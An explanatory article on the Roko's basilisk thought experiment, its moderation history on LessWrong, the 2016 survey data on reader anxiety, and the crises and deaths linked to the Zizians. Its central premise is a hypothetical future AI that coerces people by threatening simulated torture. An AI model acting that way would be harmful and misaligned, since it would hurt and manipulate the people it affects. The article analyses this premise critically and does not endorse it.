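RationalWiki's article describes the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI projects. LessWrong members objected that nobody had produced an example of someone using it that way. A possible example appeared outside LessWrong in June 2026. *Beyond the Infohazard* (ACCESS Newswire, 2026), a press release from a project called RokoProof, invited people to put their names in a permanent public record of support for safe AI. It suggested that if a superintelligence ever examines human history, those who stayed silent will have left no record.

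Supporters can earn "Proof Units" by donating, publishing material about AI safety, or recruiting others, in which case they receive a percentage of the recruits' units. Early contributors earn more. RokoProof says it holds more than $353,000, which it will spend on the registry, publicity and alignment research. These are the project's own promotional claims. The release lists its press contact as "Roko" but does not say that this person wrote the 2010 post. It also gives no reason to think that a future AI would consult the registry or care who had paid.

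### The return of open discussion

About two and a half years after Roko's post, while the ban was still in place, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and took part in it. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own page on the basilisk, nearly a year after users had asked for one. Moderators could still remove especially poor discussions.

Since then, LessWrong users have written at length about acausal trade under their own names or usual pseudonyms, as in Armstrong's series and Matolcsi's plan for bargaining with an unaligned AI. People also discuss the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Critch's reassurance about the risks of acausal trade drew objections, but nobody deleted it. A LessWrong post defending the basilisk begins with a warning that lets anxious readers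 decide whether to continue.

Roko also came back, and in October 2020 he started a page of brief posts on LessWrong, *Roko's Shortform* (Roko, 2020). That year he argued that the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager also defeats the basilisk.

Members still disagree about whether such ideas damage the community's reputation. The Alignment Forum account cites Peter Hurford, who argues that if people promote too many strange ideas at once, nobody will take any of the ideas seriously. Ozy Frantz answers that openly strange ideas attract an audience willing to consider new ones. Both may be right, since the basilisk could put off a conventional computer scientist and still interest someone who enjoys unorthodox arguments.

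### The response from academics

Academic decision theorists have mostly ignored the basilisk but have engaged with the theories behind it. Philosophers such as Schwarz and MacAskill have criticised functional decision theory in detail, and computer scientists such as Conitzer and Oesterheld study players who simulate each other. None of this work depends on a future AI punishing anyone, and much of it would be of interest without Roko's post.

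In the 2014 discussion of the *xkcd* comic, one LessWrong user predicted that if Yudkowsky's institute published enough serious research, the affair would fade within ten years or become a story about "eccentric academics being eccentric". That has partly happened in universities, but the basilisk is still one of the first things many people learn about the rationalist community from the press.

### A flaw in reasoning or a moderation error?

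Critics see the affair as a sign of flaws in how LessWrong taught people to think. One LessWrong user argued that other atheists laugh when they hear about the basilisk, and that plenty of groups have interesting ideas without frightening themselves. RationalWiki blames habits such as multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms and treating a distant copy as oneself. People who learn not to dismiss a conclusion for sounding absurd lose a common defence against bad arguments.

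Another user replied that anyone with an imagination will sometimes have absurd ideas. People should be slow to believe a new argument because nobody has yet worked out what is wrong with it, but they can still consider it. Most LessWrong users seem to have considered these ideas without being quick to believe them.

LessWrong's defenders say that outsiders mistook a moderation error for a shared belief. The evidence supports them on the main point, since RationalWiki at first inferred what members believed from what Yudkowsky had deleted, and other publications repeated the inference. But "moderation error" understates a policy that lasted five years. Yudkowsky adopted it partly because he thought a variant of the argument might be dangerous, and that fear came from ideas about decision theory that he had taught on the site. Critics have a stronger case when they discuss his judgement and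 its influence on worried readers than when they describe what the community as a whole believed.

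## What harm has been reported, and what caused it?

People have blamed acausal ideas for nightmares, mental breakdowns and violent deaths. Some of the evidence comes from people describing their own fears. Much of it is second-hand, and some is only inference by critics or journalists about what someone else was thinking.

### From one person's nightmares to "several users"

The earliest report is second-hand. Roko mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares and wished to remain anonymous. He brought the case up to answer the objection that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it, so the report supported his argument.

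When Yudkowsky wrote of damage to some readers, he may have known of other cases or been thinking of the same person. *Slate*'s later claim about several users may also be based on that one case.

RationalWiki's editors heard directly from frightened readers. Their article *Roko's basilisk* reports that some people suffered "serious psychological distress" even when they were fairly sure that the problem was silly. The claim is plausible, because people can be frightened of things they consider very unlikely, and a good counterargument may not calm them. The abstract of Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also mentions anxiety on the forum. Neither the article nor the abstract says how many people were affected.

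In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk. He meant that no future AI had been given a reason to punish anyone, so his statement is consistent with the reports of distress.

First-hand accounts are rarer. Roko said he regretted having learned about these ideas. Another LessWrong user, who thought a basilisk might exist, wrote that the prospect of its punishments might force them to give in.

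### What the 2016 survey found

The only substantial figures come from the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and related communities. Its organisers gave the basilisk its own section because they thought one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Of the 2,077 people who answered the first question, 1,521 (73%) said they knew what the thought experiment was.

The next survey question was, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and the other 79.4% said no. The question after that, about the longest time people had spent worrying, is more informative, because a moment's unease was enough for a yes to this one.

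| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to three months | 19 | 1.3% |
| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% |

Of the 804 people who said they had worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour and 93 (12%) for a day or longer. The organisers gave the first figure as about 94%, but that is the share of everyone who answered, including the 714 who had never worried. The answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 804 people reported spending time worrying but only 331 reported any anxiety. Many of the 804 may have counted a few seconds' thought as worry.

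When the survey asked whether people were worrying at the time, 29 said yes, and another 60 said they were only because they worried about everything. Together they made up 5.5% of those who answered, and the organisers suspected that a page full of questions about worry had unsettled a few people.

Only 75 people, or 5.1% of those who answered, thought Roko's argument was correct. Another 23.1% said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8% said it was wrong. The 5.1% may be too high, because some people give absurd answers to any survey, and eight of the 75 had said they didn't know what the basilisk was.

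Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more strongly linked to that anxiety. This suggests the idea mostly hurt people who were already prone to intrusive worries. The harm is still real, and a forum with many such readers has more reason to be careful.

The survey also tested whether fear of the basilisk increased donations to Yudkowsky's institute. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, and so were people who had worried about it. But those who thought it correct had given $6,601, about 5% of all reported donations, which matches their share of the respondents. Among those who had worried, the most common donation was $10. People who worry about the basilisk probably worry about AI in general, which would explain why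 more of them donate.

Only 25 of 1,518 respondents had ever worried for a week or more, which is evidence against widespread terror in the community. The survey can't rule out a few severe cases, because the respondents were volunteers and people badly hurt by the idea might have left the community or avoided the survey.

About 22% of survey respondents thought that ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for social reasons. The survey's example was that a cult might use them.

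### Crises around two organisations

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had close ties to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Several people in the circle around these organisations went through serious mental crises, and some have written about their experiences.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published the best-known account on LessWrong in October 2021. Taylor had had a psychotic episode in 2017. She described a very secretive workplace where people believed a small group might decide the fate of the world. Scott Alexander replied that a separate social circle she belonged to deserved more attention than her employer, and others disputed his version.

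This is first-hand evidence of what Taylor experienced, but it doesn't establish what caused her illness. The argument that followed was mainly about secrecy, drugs and the influence of particular people, rather than acausal threats. The belief that AI may soon kill everyone is frightening enough without any theory about predictors, and far more people around MIRI held it than believed in the basilisk.

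### How the Zizians formed

The most serious allegations concern a group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota. Its members don't use the name, and they deny having a leader or even being a group. According to New Humanist, there were never more than a dozen of them.

LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. In 2017 she began recruiting people to live on boats, partly because housing was expensive. They bought an old tugboat and sailed it from Alaska, but couldn't maintain it, and some of them moved into trailers and box trucks.

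CFAR staff became concerned about LaSota's behaviour and stopped inviting her to events. She and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of misusing donations, discriminating against trans women and ignoring the suffering of animals. Most of the group were transgender or non-binary, and nearly all were committed vegans. In 2019 four of them, including LaSota, protested in robes and masks outside a CFAR retreat. A caller led police to believe they were armed, and officers arrested all four. The protesters sued over their treatment, but a court dismissed the case. Around this time an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

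Some of the group later lived on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued. After one of them allegedly threatened him with a knife, he began carrying a pistol.

### Six deaths and the charges

News agencies link six deaths to the Zizians. Two of the dead, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were associates of the group who died in confrontations with other people, so the total is not a count of murders by the group.

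| Who died | What prosecutors allege | The case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Two others took part in an attack on Lind and are responsible for her death, although Lind shot her in self-defence | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle took part in killing them | Murder charges since June 2026; she has denied killing them |
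| Curtis Lind, 17 January 2025 | A 22-year-old data scientist killed him, allegedly to stop him testifying about the 2022 attack | Murder charge; no verdict |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut opened fire on Maland, a Border Patrol agent, during a traffic stop; another agent killed Bauckholt | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty; prosecutors want the death penalty |

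In February 2026, seven people with ties to the Zizians were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The same month, Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported that one member had left a Maryland jail on bail. By late 2026, none of the murder cases had reached a verdict.

LaSota doesn't face a murder charge. Police arrested her, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. The state charged them with drug, gun and trespassing offences, and the court postponed their trial from February to June 2026. LaSota has also pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. In March 2026 the judge in that case agreed to have experts assess whether she was fit to stand trial.

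Zajko has given the most public denial. More than a year before prosecutors charged her, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a statement in which she wrote, "My friends and I aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people." The Baltimore Banner noted her denial when it reported the charges. In her court filings, she accuses the police and prosecutors of lying and says the authorities are framing Youngblut. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the Pennsylvania prosecutor told reporters that if Zajko didn't fire the gun herself, she was on the side of those who did. He doesn't believe that she acted alone.

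New Humanist reports at least seven deaths, a total that may include a follower who died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed that death on a form of sleep deprivation the group practised. LaSota defended the practice. The allegation is second-hand, and nobody has established what led to the suicide.

### What the group believed about threats

Acausal ideas did matter to LaSota. As the *New York Times* reported in 2025, she wrote on her blog that she had come to expect a terrible punishment if she kept trying to save the world. She thought all the hostile AIs would join forces and torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

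Roko's AI wants to save humanity and punishes people who don't help enough, whereas LaSota feared hostile AIs that punish people for helping. Avoiding one punishment would therefore mean risking the other, which is the same difficulty that the "many gods" objection raises for Pascal's wager.

According to New Humanist, she also believed that a superintelligence would agree with her that eating meat was akin to murder, and would punish people who ate it. That belief doesn't depend on acausal reasoning, since an AI that punishes people because it thinks they deserve it is not trying to influence what they did earlier.

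The group's writings drew heavily on timeless decision theory. Members took it to require absolute resistance to wrongdoing, including blackmail and social norms they thought immoral. New Humanist compares LaSota's "timeless decisions" to Kant's test of whether everyone could act in the same way. The comparison captures the moral tone, but Yudkowsky's theory is narrower than Kant's test. It links only decisions that depend on the same computation, and most people's decisions don't.

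The theory also gives little support to resisting everyone at any cost. A hypothetical tenant might owe $50,000 and be willing to pay $10,000,000 to avoid death or prison, which resistance could lead to. By the earlier formula, refusing to pay the rent is the better policy only if the landlord misjudges fewer than about one tenant in 200. Real landlords can't predict people that well. Most would also sue for the rent even if they expected a fight, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't deter them. Police officers and courts are even harder to deter, because they are supposed to enforce the law against people who resist.

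A person can still act on a misreading of a theory. Someone who sees every demand as blackmail, and thinks that yielding once invites more, might escalate a dispute that other people would settle. So far it is conjecture that this explains the group's conflicts, though outsiders have readily seen them this way. The alleged motive for killing Lind was to silence a witness, which can be explained without decision theory. In Vermont, the Border Patrol started the encounter after a database wrongly showed that Bauckholt's visa had expired. Agents had been watching her and Youngblut for days because a hotel employee had reported seeing a gun. A rule of never giving in could have affected what happened next, but no published evidence shows that it did.

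The person accused of killing Lind dictated a long statement to reporters from jail, addressed to Yudkowsky and describing its author as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." The defendant's past admiration for Yudkowsky does not establish a motive for the killing.

### The claim that decision theory has killed people

The LessWrong contributor who proposed the lethal version of mechanical blackmail made the strongest claim about acausal reasoning, that functional decision theory had led several gifted rationalists to kill themselves or get themselves killed.

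In this account, the danger comes from a change in how people see themselves. They first accept that an agent should do what is best across all the situations it might have been in. They then begin to think of themselves as spread across many worlds, and their life in this one seems expendable. Ordinary events seem cosmically important, and a self-destructive choice can feel heroic. The contributor thought that unusually conscientious people were most at risk, and that the best protection was to care enough about oneself to see such a sacrifice as cruel.

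The contributor clearly knew this way of thinking from experience, and admitted to being fond of it and still using a modified version, so the description is worth taking seriously. But the post is weak evidence about the deaths. It names no victims and cites no letters, diagnoses or witnesses, although it calls the relevant class of problems "Zizlike". Commenters mostly argued about whether the blackmail problem was logically possible.

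The theory also does not require the beliefs that the post describes. An FDT agent can reason about situations that might have occurred without thinking that they are real, just as someone can insure a house without believing that it burned down in another world. Whatever happened to the people the contributor had in mind, the danger seems to begin when someone goes from comparing policies to treating their own life as a small part of something larger. Religious and political movements have led people to do the same without using decision theory.

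### Isolation, sleep loss and group pressure

Far more people know of these ideas than have come to harm. In the 2016 survey alone, 1,521 people knew about the basilisk, and there were about twelve Zizians. Even if all twelve had been violent, which nobody alleges, and all had taken the survey, they would have been less than 1% of those who knew. So exposure to the ideas is not enough to explain what happened. The same reasoning applies to any other single cause, since many people are poor, isolated or short of sleep and never hurt anyone.

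A combination of causes is more believable, and New Humanist describes one. The group's members felt excluded from the rationalist mainstream, partly because they were trans, and their strict veganism isolated them further. They couldn't afford Bay Area rents, so they lived closely with people who shared their beliefs. Io Dodds, a trans journalist who was drawn to some of the same ideas, told the magazine about "the vertigo of it, the compulsion", and the sense that the world was at stake. The ideas became less compelling to her as her transition progressed and she found other things to ground her life. Her account suggests why most people who feel this attraction come to no harm.

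Dodds also thinks that most people have a "little alarm" that goes off when a chain of apparently logical steps leads somewhere monstrous. Rationalists practise ignoring it, because an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. This does no damage in a philosophy seminar, but it removes a safeguard in a group that has decided some people no longer count as people. This explanation does blame the community's habits of thought, but the habit is much more general than acausal reasoning.

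The group deprived themselves of sleep to "jailbreak" their minds, which may have made matters worse, since severe sleep deprivation can cause paranoia and hallucinations in healthy people. The practice accompanied a theory that the two halves of the brain can have different genders and values, and that either half may be good or evil. Someone who accepts this theory may come to rely on the group to tell them which of their thoughts to trust.

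The role of illness is harder to judge. An assessment of LaSota's fitness for trial concerns whether she can follow the proceedings now. It doesn't show that she was ill earlier, or that illness led anyone to commit a crime. A CFAR employee said that LaSota had sought out trans women who were vulnerable and isolated. If so, some members may have been struggling before they joined. But CFAR's staff had been in conflict with LaSota for years and were not neutral witnesses.

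Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, put some of the blame on her own community's beliefs. She told the *New York Times* that people who expect AI to bring either utopia or death for everybody are already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. If the whole future is at stake, almost any sacrifice, or harm to people who stand in the way, can seem justified. Her criticism is somewhat more credible because it reflects on her own organisation.

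In a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan compared the Zizians with other rationalist groups that had gone wrong, drawing on interviews with people who had been involved. Brennan blames much of the harm on isolation and on groups spending their time analysing one another's minds. Members with outside friends and ordinary jobs had more chances to notice that something was wrong. The comparison is useful because the other groups had their own doctrines and harmed people without any dispute over blackmail or simulated torture. But it covers only a few groups, chosen because they failed, so it can't show how often similar groups turn out well.
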